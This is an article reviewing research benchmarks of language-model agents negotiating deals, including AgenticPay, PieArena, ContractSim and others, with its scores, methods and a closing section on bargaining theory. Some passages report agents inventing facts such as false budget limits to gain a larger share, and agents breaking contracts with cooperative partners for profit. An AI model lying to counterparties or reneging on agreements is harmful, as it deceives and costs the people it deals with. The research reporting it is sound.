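The "efficiency" score here measures speed and falls with each additional round. Quality is the Nash product on a scale from 0 to 1, reaching 1 only when the two sides create the whole joint surplus and share it evenly.

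| Deal in round one | Gains, tenant / landlord | Share of joint surplus reached | Quality | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent $1,410, no parking | $90 / $90 | 60% | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| Rent $1,370, with parking | $270 / $30 | 100% | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| Rent $1,490, with parking | $150 / $150 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

The agents in the first row missed the parking space and split what remained evenly, so each side gets 0.3 of the possible surplus. Their quality is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36 and their score is 10 + 28.8 + 10 = 48.8. In the second row, the agents found the parking space, but the tenant took 90% of the gains. Their quality is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.36, so their score is the same.

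The first of these pairs should look for better terms, while the second has already found an efficient deal and only the split is uneven. A developer cannot tell from GlobalScore which problem an agent has. For example, a first-round score of 42.3 could come from an even split of 53% of the surplus or from a 92/8 split of all of it.

Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the deals with the frontier. Here they record the joint surplus separately from the product of the two gains, and they omit the factor of 4 from the product, so its highest possible value is 0.25. Both 48.8-point deals have a product of 0.09, but one has a joint surplus of 0.6 and the other has a joint surplus of 1.

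### How much value the agents found

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average GlobalScore in the revised version, at 42.3. The other columns in the table below count a negotiation as zero if it failed or if the deal left one side worse off than if it had walked away.

| Model | GlobalScore | Joint surplus | Smaller of the two gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.075 |
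| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Highest possible | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agents rarely failed to agree. Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. In the frontier analysis, each model's deals captured on average only 57% to 67% of the maximum joint surplus. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both close to the frontier and fairly divided. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5 agents captured much more of the maximum joint surplus, 96.0%, in a business-school negotiation.

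The joint surplus in the table is lower, at 0.29 to 0.54, and timeouts are too rare to explain the difference. A model whose deals average 0.57 would still average about 0.52 overall if 8.2% of its negotiations timed out. Most of the remaining drop for the weakest models must come from deals that one side should have refused.

The gap between proprietary and open-weight models is larger than the variation between runs. Across three runs, Gemini averaged 42.1 (standard deviation 0.9) and Qwen3-VL averaged 24.8 (standard deviation 1.7). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within about half a point of each other, so their order means little. The top of the ranking also depends on how the terms are valued. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts so that each further improvement in a term was worth less than the last, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved slightly ahead of Gemini on the product of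 gains.

Gemini did worse in larger markets. Its GlobalScore was 47.3 with one buyer and one seller but 40.6 in markets with more participants, and its joint surplus fell from 0.58 to 0.52. In the price-only version, scores generally rose with the number of buyers and sellers, which Liu and colleagues attributed to agents having more potential partners and better alternatives. The trend may have reversed when other terms were added because competition can move a price towards a reasonable level but doesn't show which terms a particular partner values. However, the two versions also used different products and models.

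The instructions may account for some of the lost value. AgenticPay's prompts describe an agent's priorities, given as weights, as private and include an instruction never to reveal its limit price. Keeping the limit price secret protects a user, since a landlord who knew that the tenant would pay $1,500 could ask for all of it. But it is harder for the landlord to discover that the tenant wants a parking space if the tenant's agent also hides its priorities. An agent that keeps both secret is following its instructions, so its low score reflects the prompt as well as its negotiating skill.

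Estimating the other side's position helps a little. On 32 of the tasks, Qwen3-VL scored 20.3 without the private notes and 24.5 with them. When the agent also simulated its opponent's replies to choose among several candidate messages, the score rose only to 25.9. Liu and colleagues explain that simulation can rank the candidates only as well as the model can infer what its opponent wants.

### Comparing agents with a random acceptable deal

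An average of 0.6 of the joint surplus is hard to judge without knowing what the agents could have got by chance. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline for negotiations over a job offer or a supplier contract. Each negotiation covers five issues with five options each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible packages. A program scores every package to find the entire Pareto frontier.

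Each side has 100 points to gain and a walk-away value of 30. The issues always have the same structure, which the following made-up job offer illustrates:

| Issue | Points at stake, candidate / employer | How the interests relate |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 35 / 15 | opposed, but matters more to the candidate |
| Start date | 15 / 35 | opposed, but matters more to the employer |
| Salary | 25 / 25 | opposed and equally important |
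| Location | 20 / 20 | both want the same option |
| Job title | 5 / 5 | opposed, and matters little |

If the parties choose the middle option on every term, each gets 50 points. They can add 20 points to the total by trading the bonus for the start date, and another 20 by choosing the location they both prefer. The best possible total is 140.

Li and colleagues created 40 scenarios and ran each one four times. Agents from two model families swapped roles, and they were either told to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed to misrepresent them. Of the 160 runs, 96.2% ended in a deal, after about six turns on average.

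Li and colleagues calculated the baseline by averaging the results of every package that gave both sides at least their walk-away value. This is the expected result for a pair that rejects unacceptable deals but otherwise chooses at random.

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal | Difference within scenarios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% | −0.4 points (−1.1 to 0.9) |
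| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% | −3.7 points (−5.1 to −2.4) |
| Best option missed on the shared-interest issue | 76.6% | 75.2% | +1.5 points (−5.6 to 8.0) |

The agents recovered only about 15% of the value that a random acceptable deal would have lost. The 0.7% is one deal out of 154, and random selection would have produced one or two. This measure counts even a slightly inefficient deal as a failure, as the near-miss at 66/66 in the first section showed, so by itself it would be weak evidence that the agents negotiated badly.

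On the shared-interest issue, the agents chose the best option no more often than chance, even though they only had to notice that both sides wanted the job to be in the same city. Psychologists have found a similar error in people, who often assume that the other side's interests conflict with their own when they do not.

Allowing agents to mislead made little difference to how much value they lost. They lost 19.5% of the joint value when told to be honest and 21.6% when free to misrepresent their priorities, and the interval for the difference includes zero. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses here, though it may matter more in AgenticPay, where the agents had no instruction to disclose anything.

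The percentages from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues appear to measure joint value in total points, without subtracting the walk-away values. In the made-up job offer, losing 20.5% of 140 points would leave about 111. Subtracting the two walk-away values would leave 51 of a possible 80 points of joint surplus, or 64%. On that scale, the agents' losses look much like those in AgenticPay.

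### What the agents believed about each other

To find out why the agents missed these gains, Li and colleagues tested what a model could infer from the completed conversations. They gave a reader model each transcript, the list of issues and a private points table, and asked it for the other party's top priority, full ranking, shared interests and walk-away value. They then changed one detail and asked again, for 2,880 probes in all. The evidence about the other party stayed the same, so any consistent change in the answers had to come from the altered detail.

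When the reader took the place of one of the negotiators, it named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the shared-interest issue only 36.9% of the time. Its average confidence was nearly the same when it got the top priority right (0.537) as when it got it wrong (0.520).

The main test was for projection, the tendency to assume that others want what we want. Li and colleagues told the reader that it was an outside analyst with its own stake in deals of this kind. In one version, the analyst's priorities matched those of the party it was judging, and in the other they were reversed. The researchers didn't change the negotiators' own points, because the earlier offers would have stopped making sense.

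The analyst model identified the party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the party's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. It would have scored the same in both versions if it had relied only on the transcript, and it would have been right every time in the matched version if it had relied only on its own priorities. The model therefore used the evidence but filled gaps with its own preferences.

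Other irrelevant changes had smaller effects. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points when the other party's messages made the same offers in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one. Describing the party as senior or junior didn't change accuracy on the top priority at all, although the reader's estimate of the walk-away value was slightly higher for a senior negotiator.

Projection doesn't explain every error. Both sides' walk-away values were 30, so a negotiator that assumed the other side's value matched its own would have been right, yet the reader was off by an average of 22.9 points. An error that large could make an agent give up on a deal the other side would accept, or make an offer the other side has to refuse.

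Li and colleagues also asked what each agent thought its partner believed about it. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation better than they track each other's actual preferences. But a single reader model answered all the probes, so part of the 72.5% may come from the same model giving consistent answers when it reads a transcript twice.

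The link between these mistaken beliefs and the lost value is also weak. Li and colleagues split the pairs in half by how accurately the reader judged the preferences. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The gap was wider on the shared-interest issue, where the more accurate half chose the best option in 26.7% of deals and the less accurate half did so in 18.8%. Li and colleagues measured these beliefs after the negotiation, so the comparison cannot show that better beliefs would have produced better deals.

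Projection appeared regardless of which model family played which role, with effects of 13.8 to 17.5 points. Still, all the findings about beliefs come from one reader model, and the findings about deals come from two model families negotiating in pairs over artificial scenarios. The reader's answers may also differ from whatever guided the agents' offers during the negotiation. The measured loss of value doesn't depend on the probes, so it would stand even if the explanation were wrong.

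### Telling agents what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether knowing the other side's priorities is enough for agents to reach efficient agreements in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026). Their agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, delivery time, trade-in value, model and warranty. They gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. The instructions also told agents to use the summary by demanding something in return for every concession and offering the other side just enough to accept.

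The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition. A gain of 0 means a side did no better than its walk-away value, and a gain of 1 means it got its ideal outcome. The two sides' gains can add up to more than 1 because each is measured on its own scale.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
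| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, but the seller's gain fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and more negotiations ended without a deal. The agents had understood the information, since by the middle of a negotiation more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were correct. In its private reasoning, one buyer listed the seller's three most important terms before either side had made an offer.

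Cosentino and colleagues then examined individual offers to see what the agents did with this knowledge. They counted an offer as a concession if it moved a term in the direction the agent believed the other side wanted. They also measured whether the offer improved the terms that mattered most to the agent making it. A seller who offers faster delivery for a higher price does both, but one who offers only faster delivery concedes without gaining anything. When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

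The sellers repeatedly gave up the model or interior they preferred without getting a higher price. In the 123 sales of one type of car, final prices followed the first price anyone proposed, an effect known as anchoring. They had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

Deals did come somewhat closer to the frontier when both sides knew each other's priorities. In a second experiment with the same model, the average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053. However, this average covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, and the share without a deal rose from 5% to 13%. If failures count as zero, the two sides' combined gain fell from about 1.05 to 1.01. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the combined gain rose from about 0.98 to 1.00. Both changes are too small to show whether knowing the other side's priorities made negotiations more productive overall.

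Cosentino and colleagues also required the agents to plan a trade before each offer by naming one term to concede and another to ask for in return. Among informed Qwen agents, this raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20% and left the distance from the frontier almost unchanged. The plans often made sense individually but worked against each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in value. The seller then offered accessories in return for lowering the trade-in value back to $5,000.

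Projection is therefore an incomplete explanation. An agent has to infer what the other side wants, work out which package would suit both, and get something in return for each concession. The car-buying agents had the information for the first step and still failed at the other two. However, the experiment used only two models. They also received ranked priorities rather than exact values, so they couldn't have calculated the best contract.

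### When agents can calculate the payoffs

Agents come much closer to the maximum when they have the formulas for both sides' profits. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of goods and the total payment. The quantity determines how much there is to share, and the payment moves money from one side to the other, like the rent in the apartment example. The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand, but only the buyer knew which it faced.

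Not counting losses from delay, the most capable of the nine models captured 98.9% of the best possible surplus, and the least capable group captured 91.0%. This suggests that agents can find an efficient contract when only one term creates value and they can calculate its effect. AgenticPay and the car purchase are harder because they involve more terms, and agents don't know, or know only roughly, how the other side values them.

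Some deals can be bad even when the average surplus is high. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. The study recommends that firms with weaker models use a program to check the profit before they sign.

Real contracts rarely come with such formulas, because their value depends on what happens after the parties sign. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, ContractSim. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks, during which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The test translates the contract into formal rules and estimates how much each side would gain if both kept to it.

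The agents usually agreed on efficient contracts when there was little uncertainty. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The agents also failed to add clauses for events such as a lost delivery unless the prompt told them to.

Even a good contract didn't guarantee a good outcome, because nothing in ContractSim forces the parties to comply. Agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16–90% of cases, often to earn more profit. Instructions or penalties that discouraged this reduced the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents then earned considerably less. AgenticPay and *Mind or Message?* score a contract when the parties agree to it, so they would not detect losses that occur afterward.

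## Business-school negotiations with a human baseline: PieArena

A random acceptable deal shows what two agents could score by luck, but a benchmark also needs people negotiating the same case to show what a skilled pair can score. PieArena, which a mainly Yale team built in 2026, has business-school students and language models negotiate cases adapted from MBA courses and scores both the same way. Zhu and colleagues call the joint surplus the "pie".

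### Six cases and three pairings

The negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs and walk-away value. At the end, each agent writes out the agreed terms in a fixed format. The deal counts only if the two versions match and stay within the case's hard limits, such as a cap on bonuses. Otherwise both sides get their walk-away values.

| Case | Subject | Who negotiates |
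|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | a job offer with several terms | students with students, models with their own copies |
| Hire Talent | a job offer with seven terms | models with other models, students with GPT-5 |
| IP License | an upfront payment and a bonus | models with other models |
| Service Quote | the price of a contractor's work | models with other models |
| Main Street | the price of a small property | students with GPT-5 |
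| Site Purchase | a sale with no acceptable deal | models with their own copies, for screening |

In IP License, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm, which pays a bonus only if a regulator approves it. The two sides can create value because they disagree about how likely approval is. Suppose the inventor thinks the chance is 60% and the firm thinks it is 20%. A $10 million bonus is then worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm $2 million in expectation, so it adds $4 million to the joint surplus. That surplus depends on the parties' beliefs, which can't both be right.

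Site Purchase tests whether agents know when to walk away. The buyer wants complete freedom to change how the site is used, but the seller will sell only if the current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so an agent that looks only at the money will think a deal is possible. A benchmark that rewarded a high agreement rate would reward agents for accepting a deal they should refuse.

Each model negotiated SnyderMed 20 times with a copy of itself. In cross-play, each model negotiated with every other model six times in each role, and the two alternated who went first. GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated with students.

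### From 326 models to 13

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They narrowed the list in several steps:

1. They removed models that often returned errors, gave empty answers or timed out, which left 232.
2. They ran Site Purchase six times with each model and kept the 149 that walked away every time.
3. They ran SnyderMed six times and kept the 20 that always reached a matching, valid deal better than walking away for both sides.
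4. They dropped models that were unstable, too slow or no longer available, along with near-duplicates, and added newly released frontier models. This produced the final 13, the newest of which dates from December 2025.

None of these checks used the size of the surplus, but the third step used SnyderMed, the same case on which the paper compares models with students. Of the 149 models that could walk away from a bad deal, 129 failed at least one of six attempts to complete a good one. The lowest average in the results, 0.754 of the maximum, therefore comes from a selected group, and a model picked at random from the original list would probably do worse.

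Six successful runs don't guarantee reliability either. A model that completes a valid deal 80% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing all six. Two of the final models, Grok 3 Mini and ERNIE 4.5, completed only 16 of their 20 SnyderMed negotiations in the main experiment.

### How much value the pairs created

The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874 of the maximum joint surplus in SnyderMed, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Zhu and colleagues compared each model's deals with the students' using a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the deals together to check whether one group tends to rank higher. Because the test uses ranks, a few extreme results have little influence. They adjusted the results for the number of models tested.

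Without any harness, three models did significantly better than the students: GPT-5 (0.960), Gemini 3 Pro (0.953) and Grok 4 (0.943). A randomly chosen GPT-5 deal would be better than a randomly chosen student deal about 79% of the time. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800). The remaining four, including GPT-5.2 (0.924), did not differ significantly from the students.

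Claude Opus 4.5's pairs left about a fifth of the surplus unused on average. The 95% interval around its average score was 0.788 to 0.812.

These scores are well above the 57–67% that agents' deals captured in AgenticPay, but the two benchmarks use different cases, models and instructions. PieArena also has no random baseline, so an average of 0.800 could mean that the agents are skilled at trading or that most sensible compromises in the case score well.

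### What the planning harness adds

Zhu and colleagues also gave each model a harness that makes it write two private documents before every message. The first records the offers so far, the best package the other side has proposed, and a guess at how much each issue matters to that side. The second is a plan for the next message, with a goal, tactics and a draft offer.

The planning instructions also include negotiating advice. The agent should open ambitiously, trade what matters little to it for what matters more, and resist any offer worse than one the other side has already made. The harness's effect therefore comes from this advice as well as from better memory.

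With the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.800 to 0.903. The improvement is statistically significant, but the remaining difference from the students is not. Six of the 13 models improved significantly, and none remained significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.970.

The averages leave out negotiations that ended without a valid deal, and there were more of these with the harness. The last column below includes them with a surplus of zero, as Zhu and colleagues define it.

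| Model | Average per deal, without / with harness | Valid deals out of 20, without / with | Average with failures as zero, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 / 0.970 | 19 / 19 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 / 0.948 | 20 / 18 | 0.95 / 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 / 0.941 | 19 / 18 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 / 0.962 | 19 / 15 | 0.81 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 / 0.895 | 18 / 16 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
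| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 / 0.903 | 19 / 20 | 0.76 / 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 / 0.860 | 20 / 12 | 0.75 / 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gains even more on this measure, but Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which improved significantly per deal, do worse with the harness than without it. Across all 13 models, the harness raises the average per deal from 0.86 to 0.92, but not the average with failures counted as zero, which goes from 0.79 to 0.78.

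Counting every failure as zero may be too harsh, because some pairs may have agreed on nearly everything but written down the terms differently. The student average may also leave out failed negotiations, so the last column is safest for comparing a model with itself.

To find out which part of the harness helped, Zhu and colleagues tested 12 of the models with the tracking notes alone. Three improved significantly, compared with six when they also had the plan. Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from the notes alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with the notes but not with the complete harness.

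The results for planning differ from those of the car-buying experiment in the previous section, where requiring Qwen agents to plan a trade before each offer led to more failures and hardly better deals. PieArena's plans cover the whole package and the best offer so far, which may keep one trade from undoing another. The two experiments used different models and cases, so this explanation remains untested.

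### Ranking agents by their share

For cross-play, Zhu and colleagues rank the models by the share of the joint surplus that each one takes. A simple average of shares would be unfair if one role were easier than the other, so they estimate skill in five steps:

1. Record y, the first side's share of the joint surplus. If it gains 60 and the other side gains 40, y is 0.6.
2. Calculate η = skill of the first side − skill of the second side + first-speaker term + role term. The first-speaker term changes sign when the other side opens, and each case has its own role term.
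3. Convert η to an expected share between 0 and 1 with μ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)). When η is 0, the expected share is one half.
4. Assume that actual shares vary around μ according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. How widely they vary depends on the case.
5. Find the skills and other terms that make all the recorded shares most likely. Only differences in skill matter, so Gemini 2.5 Flash serves as the zero point.

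In Service Quote, without the harness, GPT-5 has a skill of 0.460 and Claude Opus 4.5 has −0.318. The difference of 0.778 means GPT-5 should get about 69% of the surplus if neither role nor speaking order matters. The role term is 0.477, which would give one role 62% of the surplus if the models were equally skilled. Speaking first is a slight disadvantage, with a term of −0.158. Depending on its role and who speaks first, GPT-5's expected share against Claude ranges from about 54% to 80%.

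Zhu and colleagues tested the method on negotiations they had left out when estimating the skills. Its predictions were off by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.9 for Elo ratings updated after each game.

None of these steps uses the size of the joint surplus. In the negotiation between A and B from the first section, suppose A takes 65% of each issue. A gains 45 points over walking away and B gains 15, so A's share is 75%. With the full trade, both gain 50 and A's share is 50%. The ranking method would rate A's agent higher for the first result, although A gets 5 points fewer and B gets 35 fewer than with the full trade. It would also rate two even splits equally even if one left 40 points unused.

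Failed negotiations don't count against an agent either, because there is no surplus to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks fourth overall without the harness, but it reached a valid deal in only 84.3% of its cross-play negotiations, the second-lowest rate of the 13.

The two measures can diverge widely. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 11th of 13 for joint surplus in SnyderMed but first in cross-play on cases with several issues. It was good at getting a large share from other models but poor at finding joint gains with a copy of itself. Its skill at claiming a large share may not fully explain the difference in rank, because the two results also involve different partners and cases.

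The order also changes from case to case. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 11th when price is the only issue, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks second in Hire Talent but tenth in IP License. Shares varied much more in Hire Talent, so each result there is weaker evidence of skill. The combined ranking for multi-issue cases is therefore closer to the IP License ranking.

A single skill number may also not describe how a model behaves with different partners. When a model negotiates with a copy of itself, the skills in step 2 cancel out, so the formula predicts that every model will get the same share in a given role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found otherwise in a supply-chain game. GPT-5.2 buyers got only 37.9% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 sellers, while two copies of Gemini 3 Pro split it almost evenly. Against models from other companies, GPT-5.2's share as a buyer rose to 54.7% and Gemini's to 66.7%. The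 study concludes that a bargaining advantage is a property of the pairing rather than of the model, though its game is different from PieArena's.

### Students against GPT-5

In Main Street, students sold a small property to GPT-5 during the last lecture of their course. Of the 89 sessions, 92.1% ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of those deals, chosen at random so that they were evenly split by whether GPT-5 used the harness and by who went first. Of the $200,000 surplus in each deal, students received 39.7% on average and GPT-5 60.3%. GPT-5's lead was significant both with and without the harness, and the harness made no significant difference to its share.

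Zhu and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to GPT-5's own ability to claim value. But the students always played the seller, so the study can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage buyers have in this case. A role advantage as large as the one in Service Quote would produce a 62/38 split between equally skilled negotiators, about the same as the split between GPT-5 and the students. Swapping the roles, or having students play each other, would separate the two.

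Hire Talent avoids the problem by assigning the roles at random. It was a take-home assignment, and students were taught about negotiations with several issues just before it. GPT-5 used the harness every time. The 55 sessions produced 51 deals, and the analysis used a balanced set of 40 of them. Students took 53.8% of the surplus, with a 95% interval of 44.5% to 62.9%, so the result is compatible with an even match. A sample of this size would probably detect a medium-sized difference but could easily miss a small one.

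These data can't show what effect the teaching had, because every student in Hire Talent received it. The students did better than in Main Street, but the case, the roles and the setting had also changed. Zhu and colleagues report the average joint surplus as 51,070 points rather than as a share of the maximum, so the study shows how students and GPT-5 divided the gains, but not whether their joint gains were larger than two students would have achieved.

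The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, claims that the agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs". The Main Street results support this if the buyer's role gave GPT-5 little advantage, but the Hire Talent results don't. MBA students also made up only 28 of the 68 participants in the Main Street analysis and 18 of the 40 in Hire Talent. Most of the others whose program is known were in other business programs.

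### How fair a baseline the students are

The students had just finished a semester of negotiation training, so they were better prepared than most people who negotiate a job offer. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Herbst and Schwarz in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. Untrained people might have set a lower baseline.

The students had mixed incentives to try hard. The exercises counted toward course participation, and students had to write an analysis of their own performance. The cash incentive was a $200 lottery for completed deals, which rewarded reaching an agreement regardless of its quality. Zhu and colleagues address this concern by citing a 1999 review of 74 experiments, which found that payment made little difference to average behavior in bargaining.

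The small number of student pairs is a more serious limit. All 23 come from one university, and sampling error alone means their true average could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.91. GPT-5's lead of 0.085 is too large for that uncertainty to explain, but an average such as GPT-5.2's 0.924 is not clearly better than the students'. The student results also give some indication of how trained students vary, because every pair is a different combination of people, whereas the 20 runs of each model repeat one system and describe only that version of it.

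The cases may also favor the models because they are adapted from teaching material, and the models' training data could include similar cases with advice on how to solve them. Zhu and colleagues have published their code and data, so later models may have been trained on PieArena itself. The researchers argue that negotiation has no fixed answer key because the result depends on the opponent. This is a good defense of the cross-play rankings but a weaker one of the joint surplus, because each case with several issues has a best package that a model could learn.

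### Lies and arithmetic errors

PieArena also records behavior that a score based on payoffs would miss. To detect lies, GPT-5 read each transcript along with both sides' private instructions and counted false factual claims, such as an invented budget limit. It did not count opinions, vague statements or wrong arithmetic as lies.

Without the harness, Gemini 3 Pro produced about 40 lies per 100 messages, compared with 34 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for Grok 4. Lies were often more frequent when models bargained only over price, where the other side can check less. For example, o4-mini's rate rose from 6 to 47.

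Agents that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points more for each standard deviation of difference in lying. A second judge, GPT-5.2, rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business, and agents with worse ratings also took slightly more. By contrast, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found that warmer agents did better on every main measure in a competition between agents that people had designed. PieArena's analysis covers only how agents divided the surplus, so it doesn't show whether lying made the deals less efficient.

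The lie counts are approximate. Zhu and colleagues had eight models judge the same transcripts, and the models agreed only weakly on lies (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human annotators, with a correlation of 0.755 over 96 transcripts. GPT-5 was also one of the negotiators, but removing judgments by models from the same family changed no model's rank by more than two places.

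PieArena also checked the agents' arithmetic. At the end of each negotiation with several issues, the agents had to state what the deal was worth to them. GPT-5.2 was always right and GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, but Grok 3 was right only 15.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4%. Grok 3 still had the second-highest joint surplus per deal in SnyderMed when it used the harness. It could find good packages, but a user who relied on its report of their value would usually have the wrong number.

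The harness made some of these problems worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may be due to the extra text it had to track. In cases with several issues, the share of GPT-4.1's deals that respected walk-away values also fell, from 96.8% to 89.6%, so about one deal in ten with the harness was worse than no deal.

### Yale's analysis of 15,000 negotiations

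PieArena is easy to confuse with another Yale project. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale researchers used simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which bargains best. The article doesn't name the models or the paper.

The source is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared as a Yale Cowles Foundation discussion paper. It describes a tournament of exactly 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The PieArena team thanks Bergemann and Ghili in its acknowledgments, but the two projects have different authors, models and data.

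In the tournament, as in Service Quote and Main Street, agents negotiate the price of a single item, so they waste surplus only when they miss a deal that would have suited both sides. Bergemann and colleagues therefore measure the deal rate as well as each agent's share, whereas PieArena's ranking leaves out failed deals.

In this tournament, the model with the largest share also had the highest deal rate. It opened with aggressive offers and then conceded enough to close. The most accommodating model had both the smallest share and the lowest deal rate when it was the buyer.

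## Bargaining when neither side knows the other's limit

Agents that bargain only over price waste value when they miss a worthwhile sale or make one that should not happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's limit is private, even perfectly rational bargainers have to miss some worthwhile sales. Agents in this setting can therefore miss some of these sales and still deserve a good score.

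### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A seller would part with an item for c or more, and a buyer would pay up to v. A sale is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c, and it then creates a joint surplus of v − c. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Each party knows its own limit, but only the range and probabilities of the other's.
- The two limits are independent and their ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
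- Each party wants only to maximise its own expected gain in money, and will misstate its limit if that helps.
- Each party can refuse to bargain, so nobody takes part at an expected loss.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads the parties to trade if and only if v exceeds c. This holds for alternating offers, sealed bids, mediation and conversation of any length.

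The obstacle is that each side can gain by misstating its limit. A buyer who would pay $100 for a bicycle but claims a limit of $80 gets a better price if the seller would accept much less, and loses the sale only if the seller's limit lies between $80 and $100. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules have to leave each side with a large enough gain, and the sales don't create enough total gain to do this for both.

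### How much two rational bargainers must lose

Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties made every worthwhile sale, the average joint surplus would be 1/6, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero. The following steps show why they can't reach it:

1. A buyer with value v would trade with probability v, because that is the chance that the seller's cost is lower.
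2. A buyer with value 0.51 can always act like one with value 0.50. It would then trade half the time and value each purchase 0.01 more, so its expected gain must be higher by at least 0.005. Adding up such steps from zero gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.
3. The same reasoning gives a seller with cost c at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
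4. Honesty therefore requires gains of 1/3 in total, but the sales create only 1/6.

The parties have to give up some sales. Suppose they trade only if v exceeds c by at least some threshold t. Then:

- surplus created = 1/6 − t²/2 + t³/3
- surplus that honesty requires = (1 − t)³/3

| Threshold t | Surplus created | Surplus that honesty requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1/8 | 0.160 | 0.223 |
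| 1/4 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

The two amounts both equal 9/64 when the threshold is 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule does better. Perfectly rational parties can therefore gain at most 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%.

About 44% of worthwhile sales have a surplus below 1/4 and are lost, but together they account for only 16% of the value. So an ideal pair would agree in just 56% of the cases where a deal was possible.

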